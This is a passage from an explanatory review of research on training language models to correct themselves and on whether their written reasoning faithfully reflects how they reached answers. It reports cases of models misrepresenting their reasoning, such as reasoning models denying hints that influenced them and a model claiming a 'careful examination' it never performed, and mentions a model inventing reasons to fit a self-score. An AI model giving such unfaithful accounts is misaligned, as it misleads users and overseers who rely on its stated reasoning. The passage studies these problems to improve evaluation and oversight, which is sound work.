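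*MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem in a different way. Its model writes code to reproduce a chart, sees the chart that the code produces, and revises the code. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, the model writes one initial version and several revisions of it, and training updates the model only on the revisions. All the revisions start from the same code, so none can get a higher reward by starting from worse code. The initial versions improved during this stage anyway. Because the model sees the chart, this is correction with outside feedback.

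### Training the model to correct individual steps

In all these methods, the model revises only after giving a complete answer. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) instead trains models to correct a mistake partway through a solution. It distinguishes solution steps, which continue the solution; error-detection steps, which flag the previous step as wrong; and fixed steps, which replace the wrong step. In the running example, these could be "3 and −2 are both solutions", "The previous step is incorrect" and "−2 fails because √4 is 2, so x = 3".

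The first phase of training uses an existing method called Step-DPO. Each of its 10,000 examples offers a correct and an incorrect next step after the same correct opening, and the model learns to prefer the correct one. The second phase uses 8,416 examples in which the opening already ends with a wrong step. The preferred continuation is a phrase such as "Wait" or "There is a mistake", followed by the correct step. The rejected one carries on from the error. The loss for each example is

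−log σ(β(Δ₊ − Δ₋)).

Here Δ₊ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the correction compared with a frozen copy of the model, and Δ₋ is the same quantity for the uncorrected continuation. The constant β sets the strength of the preference, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the correction becomes more likely relative to the uncorrected continuation.

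The full method is called SFS-DPO. A variant, SFS-DPO-R, adds GPT-4o's explanation of the error. The table shows the average gain in final accuracy over the original model, in percentage points, for seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. GaoKao2023 comes from Chinese university entrance exams, and OCW from undergraduate science courses.

| Benchmark | First phase only | SFS-DPO | SFS-DPO-R |
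|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| GaoKao2023 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| OCW | 1.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

Most of the gain on MATH and GaoKao2023 came from the first phase, which doesn't teach correction. The second phase added more on OCW, but that benchmark has only 272 problems.

The second phase depended on the first. On MATH, training two versions of Qwen2-7B on corrections alone left both at 53.1%, below the 53.9% and 55.7% they had scored before either phase. With both phases, they reached 55.6% and 58.6%. Mixing reasoning and correction examples in a single phase gave 53.3% and 56.9%.

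### Did the models detect more errors?

The evidence on detection is harder to interpret. With Llama-3.1-8B, SFS-DPO flagged 33.2% of wrong steps, compared with 49.9% and 54.6% for two earlier methods, LEMMA and S²R. But SFS-DPO had higher final accuracy, and the researchers conclude that it corrects more selectively. LEMMA and S²R both scored below the original Llama model on MATH and GSM8K, however, so outperforming them is a weak test. The comparison also omits how many wrong steps the original model flagged, so it doesn't show whether SFS-DPO improved detection.

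Selectivity also depends on how often a model objects to correct steps, which the researchers don't report. Every example in the second phase contains an error, so the model never trains on a correct step that it should leave alone. Their other measure, the "self-correction rate", is ambiguous because they define it as the share of self-correcting solutions that end up right but discuss it as the frequency of self-correction. For Llama, it fell from 37.0% to 28.8% with SFS-DPO, which could mean either fewer corrections or less successful ones.

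One printed correction reaches the right answer without a valid argument. The problem asks for the maximum of a² + b² + c² + d² when a, b, c and d are non-negative and add up to 1. The model derives an upper bound of 1 from an inequality that doesn't imply it, then wrongly concludes that the maximum is 1/4. It flags the error and answers 1, which is correct, but it never shows that the sum of squares can reach 1 (it does when one number is 1 and the rest are 0).

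### Rewarding an accurate assessment

A reward based on the final answer would give full marks to a solution of √(x + 6) = x that answers 3 without justifying the rejection of −2. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write complete proofs and assess them. A separate model, the verifier, scores each proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. By these standards, the solution above would not deserve full marks.

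Before this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore had it write a proof followed by an assessment and a score. If the verifier gives the proof a score of s and the model gives itself s′, the reward is

0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m,

provided that the response follows the required format. The factor m measures the quality of the written assessment, including whether the problems it describes really exist. Without such a check, a model could give a flawed proof the right score and invent the reasons. The table shows the reward when m = 1.

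| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The model earns more by admitting a flaw in its proof than by denying it, but it earns the most for a proof without flaws. If it spoiled a correct proof and then assessed it accurately, its reward would fall from 1 to 0.24. Unlike a reward for improvement, this one doesn't require the answer to change, so the model still earns something for reporting a flaw it can't repair.

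The results suggest that the model can judge its own proofs to a useful degree. Shao and colleagues had the model make 32 separate attempts at each of 31 olympiad-level problems, revising each proof until it gave itself full marks or reached a limit. Allowing more revisions raised the average quality of the final proofs, and the proofs the model scored highest were much better than average. However, the model had learned to match the judgements of the same verifier that graded these proofs.

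Human experts judged that the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. These scores measure final proofs after an extensive search, which began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 assessments of each. The scores don't show how much the reward for self-assessment contributed, because Shao and colleagues don't compare the model with one trained without that reward. They write that the model typically identified the real flaws in proofs it couldn't complete, but give no detection or false-alarm rates.

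### Which reports separate the effects?

Of the three main reports, only the one on SCoRe lets readers distinguish better first answers from better repair. It gives the accuracy of the first and second answers, how often answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and results for a model trained to answer once. It doesn't measure detection, so the model may have repaired an answer by solving the problem again rather than by finding the error. The SFS-DPO report shows higher final accuracy but doesn't give the accuracy the models would have had without correcting themselves. The *DeepSeekMath-V2* report gives strong final results and indirect evidence of detection, but doesn't count the flawed proofs the model repaired or the sound ones it damaged.

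None of the three papers reports separate results for extraneous solutions. Researchers could give a model the matched equations before and after self-correction training, and record its first answer, its verdict on that answer and its final answer. If training taught the model to substitute candidate solutions into the original equation before answering, it would give {3} more often as its first answer to √(x + 6) = x, leaving fewer errors to correct. A reward based on improvement from the first answer to the final one would then register less self-correction.

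## How can a real check be told from a fluent rationalisation?

Suppose a model solves √(x + 6) = x, finds the candidates 3 and −2, and writes, "Checking, x = −2 fails, so we discard it." The sentence is true and the answer is right, but the model doesn't show the substitution, so a reader can't tell why it dropped −2. It may have worked out that √4 is 2, not −2. It may have dropped −2 for being negative and then written the kind of sentence that usually follows. Or it may have settled on 3 before it wrote any algebra.

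The sentence reports a real check if the model worked out that √4 isn't −2, even though the arithmetic isn't written out. If the model dropped −2 for being negative, or had already settled on 3, the sentence is a post-hoc rationalisation, a justification for an answer the model reached another way.

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. Whether the answer depends on the text is a separate matter. A model could test −2 internally, reject it, and then accurately describe the test in a sentence that had no effect on the answer.

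### Influences that models leave out

In early studies, researchers planted a known influence in the prompt and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added text that suggested a particular answer. The suggestions shifted models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them, as *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts. The same paper describes later cases in which reasoning models denied seeing hints that had influenced their answers. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) cite a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

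A tester could adapt this design to √(x + 6) = −x, whose solution is −2, by adding a hint that a classmate got 3. If the model answers −2 without the hint, but writes that −2 fails and answers 3 when given the hint, the hint explains the answer better than the supposed check does. Failing to mention the hint would be weaker evidence of rationalisation, because a model might notice the classmate's answer, substitute both candidates anyway, and report only the substitution. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint.

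Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found mismatches without planting anything. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, where the right answer to one question is Yes and to the other is No. When asked whether India's Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered No in 198 of 200 responses, and in the printed response it reasoned correctly from the hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered No in 126 of 200 responses, and in the printed response it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

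The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards Yes or No on questions of that type. The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. Some of these results might have arisen because the order of the places changed which facts a model recalled. Recall can't explain all of them, because in a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the models changed their argument without recalling inconsistent facts.

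Their mathematical examples come closer to a false claim of checking. In one, the task is to find the positive integers n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n ≥ 2. Its answer, n = 1, was right, but the response contains no such examination. It also misreported its successful test for n = 1, giving the values as b = 3 and c = 2 but calculating with b = 2 and c = 3.

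In a separate conversation, the same model judged the leap from one failed case to all n ≥ 2 invalid. Like Kawada and Kellis's separate trials, this shows that the model could recognise the problem, but not that it did so while writing. However, when Arcuschin and colleagues generated new responses to problems with a confirmed shortcut, 65% of the responses contained one, compared with a baseline of 18.8%.

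Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. That seems right for substitution checks. If a model writes that −2 fails in √(x + 6) = −x, there is good reason to distrust the response, because −2 is a solution. The same statement about √(x + 6) = x is correct, but the model could have written it without substituting −2 into the equation.

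### Does the answer depend on the text?

Researchers can also edit a trace and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut its reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. The written reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on the algebra word problems in AQuA.

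Lanham and colleagues also planted a mistake in one sentence of the model's working and let the model continue. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the working, so the model calculated 6% instead of the correct 7.2%. Since 6% wasn't an option, it chose 4.67%. The researchers describe this as choosing the closest option, but 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%. The model had followed the altered number even though the original was still in the question.

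Jia and Mu updated this test by altering one reasoning step, deleting everything after it, and making the model continue from there. They used only questions the model had originally answered correctly. Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU (a broad set of knowledge questions), and 40.9% on the harder reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu conclude that on easy tasks the model's answer does not depend on its reasoning, so the trace is uninformative.

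This conclusion goes too far, because a model that ignores a planted error may still have used its own correct steps, detected that the altered number didn't fit, and gone back to the question. It is also hard to establish whether the model's output mentioned the discrepancy. Depending on its instructions, an AI judge labelled between 4.0% and 89.2% of the continuations that reached the right answer as silently bypassing the error.

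Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the explained variation in error-following to task difficulty and only 0.8% to the type of alteration. But their results for individual tasks suggest that the type can matter a great deal. The model followed misleading sentences in 18.6% to 24.2% of cases across three computational tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, including multistep arithmetic. When Jia and Mu altered numbers in multistep arithmetic instead, the rate was 64.5%. A low score for a substitution line could therefore reflect how the experimenter altered it.

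### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tried to measure the influence of individual steps. They released the work in October 2025 and later revised it to include newer models. Their True-Thinking Score treats each sentence as a step and measures its effect as follows:

1. Let the model finish its reasoning, and record its final answer.
2. Cut the trace just after the step, add "The final result is", and record the probability the model gives to that final answer. Repeat with the numbers in the step slightly altered. The difference between the two probabilities is the step's effect with its context intact.
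3. Alter the numbers in all the earlier steps as well, and again compare the original step with its altered version. The difference is the step's effect with its context perturbed.
4. Average the absolute sizes of the two effects.

In symbols,

TTS = (|E₁| + |E₀|) / 2,

where E₁ is the effect with the context intact and E₀ the effect with it perturbed. Suppose the model gives its final answer a probability of 0.97 after the original step and 0.96 after the altered one, so E₁ is 0.01. With the earlier numbers altered, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.15, so E₀ is 0.40. The score is (0.01 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.205.

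A test that kept the context intact would have found an effect of only 0.01, because the earlier steps already supported the answer. Altering those steps shows that this one could support it too. Because the score uses absolute values, it measures only the size of a step's influence, so a step that leads the model towards a mistake can score as high as one that corrects a mistake.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has almost no causal effect, and report the share of steps that score 0.005 or less. On MATH, these made up nearly 60% of steps for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for the roughly trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most were intermediate calculations, but some were self-verification.

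Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved Nemotron3-Super-120B's accuracy on MATH, while removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. The scores therefore contain information about which steps a model needs to answer. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller Nemotron model on 300 pruned traces. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, and its responses shrank from 732 tokens to 488. They report this as a 66% reduction, but the responses shrank by one third, to about 67% of their original length.

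Chen and colleagues, whose study found mostly superficial checks in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, also estimated how necessary each step was by replacing steps with incompatible alternatives and letting the model continue. Across ten questions, pruning steps that seemed dispensable raised the average estimate from 0.41 to 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of that rise follows from how they chose which steps to remove.

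Neither result shows that the discarded steps were useless when the model wrote them. Once a check has passed, omitting it from the finished solution doesn't affect the answer. To find out whether training on pruned traces removed useful checks, researchers would need to test the model on problems where the first answer tends to be wrong and a check would reveal the error.

The score's standard alteration, which adds or subtracts up to 3 from the numbers in a sentence, also works poorly on substitution checks. Applied to "√4 = 2, not −2, so −2 fails", it might produce "√5 = 3, not −1, so −1 fails". The arithmetic is now wrong, but the conclusion is still that a negative candidate fails. A near-zero score could therefore mean either that the model's answer didn't depend on the check or that the altered check led to the same answer. A better alteration would reverse the verdict by changing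 "fails" to "works".

### A check that passes should change nothing

Zhao and colleagues give two examples of decorative self-verification, and in both the model was confirming a right answer. In one, it simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then repeated the simplification. Altering the numbers in this check changed the model's confidence in cot x by less than one part in 100 billion. In the other, it calculated the side of an octagon as 4.14 inches, recalculated it using √2 to more decimal places, and got 4.14 again.

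The small effect doesn't establish their claim that such steps give only an appearance of self-verification. Both a real check and an empty one should leave a right answer unchanged. Altering the check makes little difference if the model already has good grounds for its answer, just as a person who has solved a problem correctly may disregard a slip in the recheck.

Some ways of labelling traces contain the same confusion. The instructions in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) use the label "unsuccessful correctness repair" for any check that doesn't replace a wrong belief with a right one. One of their examples is "Plugging it back in, it works", though that check may have been sound. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), on AI agents that work through a command line, uses more suitable categories, in which a check can expose an error, support a pass, or give no usable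 result. Substituting 3 into √(x + 6) = x supports a pass, and substituting −2 exposes an error.

The average effect of a model's checks can be misleading when most of them confirm right answers. Suppose a model makes 100 real checks. Ninety confirm right answers and have no effect, while ten expose wrong answers and each changes the probability of the final answer by 0.80. The average effect is only 0.08, and 90% of the checks look decorative. This mix is realistic, because Kang and colleagues found that over 90% of reflections in reasoning models repeated the previous answer.

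Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, draw a similar inference from models' internal activations. After each step, they estimated the probability that the model gave to the correct answer and compared it with whether the answer had appeared in the text. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps on average across nine models. In the most common kind of mismatch, 58.0% of the total, the estimated probability barely moved while the model kept writing. They call these "confabulated steps", but note that the label describes a pattern in time and doesn't rule out that the steps contribute to the computation.

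In 314 responses with such steps, the committed answer never changed during one of them. That adds little, because the study selected steps that hardly changed the probability. A more informative result is that replacing the text of these steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, but we would expect the same if they were real checks that confirmed the answer. The method is also unsuited to equations with extraneous solutions, because it treats the answer as stated as soon as the correct value appears. "x = 3 or x = −2" would therefore count as reaching the answer 3 before the model had tested either value.

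A check can also be redundant without being fake. A model might note before squaring that x must be non-negative, and later substitute −2 as well. Removing either check would leave the other, so each would seem unnecessary when tested alone. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), which measures what happens when a step is removed, acknowledges that if a model had several genuine routes to an answer, its reasoning would look decorative. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) gives a formal example in which a decisive step has no total effect on about one run in ten, even though its direct effect on those runs is 0.25.

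Perturbing the context is meant to deal with redundancy, but a near-zero score is still ambiguous. The model may give its original answer a probability near 1 in both trials because it recovers the answer from the question, which the researchers leave unaltered. Or it may give that answer a probability near 0 in both because it follows the corrupted working and ignores a correct check. Researchers can tell these cases apart from the two probabilities, but not from the score, which depends only on their difference.

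Zhao and colleagues illustrate the more worrying case. After they corrupted the earlier working, a model wrote a wrong answer even though its context contained a correct self-verification step. Because the check should have changed the answer but didn't, this is much better evidence of an unused check than an unaltered cot x or a second 4.14.

Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning written after the conclusion is settled can still be faithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives some evidence for treating such post-hoc reasoning and unfaithful reasoning as separate things. In its experiments, answers tended to stay the same with and without written reasoning when the model's initial belief was strong, while unfaithful reasoning was more common when the belief was weak.

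### Four ways to test the written check

A real check is easiest to tell from a rationalisation in cases where the check ought to fail, or where a habit and a check would lead to different answers. Such cases are easy to construct with equations solved by squaring. Suppose the trace contains the line "For −2, √4 = 2, not −2, so −2 fails." A tester could swap the sign of the equation's right-hand side, corrupt the line so that −2 passes, delete the line, or make the model answer before reaching it.

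Changing the sign of the right-hand side turns the running example, √(x + 6) = x, into its partner in the matched set, √(x + 6) = −x. Squaring either equation gives x + 6 = x², so a tester can follow either question with the same derivation of the two candidates from the squared equation. The derivation is valid in both cases, so any difference in what the model writes next must come from the original equation, apart from random variation between responses.

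The table lists the main outcomes. For the last three changes, the question is √(x + 6) = x.

| Change | Outcome | What it would show | What it would leave undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the sign | The model accepts −2 and rejects 3 | The verdict depends on the original equation | Whether the written substitution or an internal calculation decided it |
| | The model still rejects −2 | The stated check is wrong | Whether a habit, a remembered answer or a failed calculation caused the error |
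| Corrupt the line | The answer becomes {3, −2} | The model can act on the line's verdict | Whether it relied on the original line or simply trusts whatever it reads |
| | The answer stays {3} | The model has another way to exclude −2 | Whether the original line was a sincere second check |
| Delete the line | The answer becomes {3, −2} | This trace needed the line | Whether its arithmetic or only its verdict mattered |
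| | The answer stays {3} | This trace didn't need the line | Whether the line was redundant or decorative |
| Force an answer before the line | The model answers {3, −2} | It hadn't yet used a reason to exclude −2 | Whether it was about to do so or needed the text to do it |
| | The model answers {3} | It could already exclude −2 | Whether it used an internal check or a habit |

No published experiment appears to have applied all four changes to equations of this kind. Each change needs repeated trials, because a model may answer the same prompt differently from one attempt to the next.

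Corrupting the line also needs a control in which a correct solution is marked wrong. For example, the tester could write "For 3, √9 = −3, so 3 fails." A model that accepts −2 in one version and drops 3 in the other is following written verdicts without testing them. A good checker would use its own correct line and reject a false one. An answer that depends heavily on the text is therefore not enough to show that the model checks carefully. If the model returned to {3} after the corruption without mentioning the error, that would be a silent repair.

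After deleting the line that contains the check, the tester has to decide whether the model may continue writing. If it may, it could write the same check again, so an unchanged answer would be weak evidence about whether the check was necessary. If it must answer immediately, it can't do any further work. Running both versions would help. Suppose the model answers {3, −2} when it must answer immediately, but writes a new substitution and answers {3} when it can continue. The written work would then seem to matter, even though the model can replace any particular line.

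Forcing an early answer is most useful when combined with the sign swap. The table below shows how many right answers three imaginary models gave on 100 pairs of equations. In each pair, the positive candidate solves one equation and the negative candidate solves the other.

| Model | Positive candidate is right: before the check | After | Negative candidate is right: before the check | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
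| A | 95 | 96 | 94 | 95 |
| B | 95 | 96 | 10 | 92 |
| C | 95 | 96 | 10 | 11 |

Models A, B and C look the same on equations where the positive candidate is right. Model A can work out which candidate is right before it writes the check, so the check only reports that result, though it would be unfair to call it a pretence. Model B tends to drop negative values, but something in the written check corrects this. Model C has the same tendency and its check doesn't correct it, so its statement that the negative candidate fails is a rationalisation.

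Even for Model B, the tester would need to show that the content of the check caused the gain, since the extra computation that comes with writing more text could also explain it. Lanham and colleagues tested that explanation by replacing the reasoning with rows of dots, and accuracy didn't improve. The same control would work here. If Model B scored 92 with a written substitution and about 10 with dots of the same length, extra length alone couldn't explain the gain.

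### Looking inside the model

Researchers can examine an open model's activations as well as its text. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through a trace. They compared the probes' predictions with the answers the model gave when forced to answer early, and with a second language model's reports of when the trace had reached an answer.

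On MMLU, the probes and forced answers often identified the final answer of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B long before the reader could. On the harder science questions in GPQA-Diamond, the gap was smaller, especially for DeepSeek-R1. There, the probes and the reader improved at almost the same rate as the trace went on. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning performative when a model is already confident in its answer but keeps writing without revealing it.

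A model may strongly favour 3 early on and still benefit from testing it, particularly in the few cases where its favourite is wrong. On MMLU, the researchers could stop the reasoning early and save up to 80% of the tokens with similar accuracy, which suggests that such cases were rare there. On GPQA-Diamond, they could save up to 30%. Neither figure shows what early stopping would do on equations where the first candidate is often extraneous.

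Their results on backtracking suggest that not all reflection is theatre. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probes also detected a large change in the predicted answer. However, the evidence that the two happened at the same step was inconsistent, and a difficult question could cause both the hesitant wording and the change of answer. Timing matters for a substitution check because we want to know whether the answer changed when the model found that −2 failed.

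Probes can show that a model's activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. High probe accuracy can also be misleading. Jia and Mu's probes appeared to distinguish ignored, corrected and followed errors with 99.9% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 75.0% on the same activations when they replaced the original keyword-based labels with better ones. The original probes had partly learned which alteration the experimenters had used.

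Steering offers a more direct test. It uses the same kind of shift in activations that made evaluators stricter in an earlier experiment. Zhao and colleagues based the shift on the difference between high-scoring steps and steps that scored zero, and applied it at a step containing an error that the model had ignored. For a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH, the shift made a right answer wrong in 49.8% of cases, compared with 2.0% for a random change of the same size. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 14.0% and 5.0%.

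The opposite shift made models ignore errors they had followed, but random shifts often did so too. On MATH, the Llama model recovered the right answer in 54.2% of cases with the intended shift and 47.9% with a random one. Each figure is the best result from any layer of the model, so chance may have inflated both.

Zhao and colleagues also steered models that had ignored a correct self-verification step and answered wrongly. At the best layer, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of cases, which suggests that some of the ignored checks contained information the models could use. But steering also tends to increase attention to the steered text, so the models may have copied a correct result from the check without repeating its reasoning. Like the earlier experiment on guided reflection, this one started only from wrong answers.

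Jia and Mu had much less success with steering. Pushing activations along a single direction taken from their probes did not change how models handled a planted error across 11,556 responses. Combining eight directions changed about 25% of the cases in which the model had followed the error. They let the model continue writing, which may have given it time to return to its usual behaviour, whereas Zhao and colleagues asked for an answer right after the step. The two studies also used different models and different methods for finding directions.

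Text edits and activation edits can disagree even on simple tasks. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) compared them on artificial lookup problems with two small Qwen3 models. Replacing activations showed that about three quarters of the stated steps influenced the answer, but editing the text gave a higher estimate in every condition. Text edits can overstate the importance of a written check because the edited sentence gives the model new evidence, which may change the answer even if the model had not relied on the original. They can also understate it when steps are redundant, since editing one of them may change nothing.

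*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) proposes comparing the dependence that a trace expresses between its steps with the dependence found in the model's predictions. In "−2 fails, so we discard it", "so" indicates that the answer depends on the failed substitution. By this measure, the sentence is faithful only if the model's answer does depend on that result.

The equations √(x + 6) = x and √(x + 6) = −x would allow a direct test. A researcher could give a model both equations with the same derivation and candidate solutions, and let it write a correct substitution for each. The researcher could then copy the activations at the substitution line from the run on √(x + 6) = −x into the run on √(x + 6) = x. If the answer changed from 3 to −2, the model would be using information stored at that line. To show that this information was the result of the check and not a stored copy of the final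 answer, the researcher would also have to copy activations from the words that compare the two sides, before the model states a verdict.
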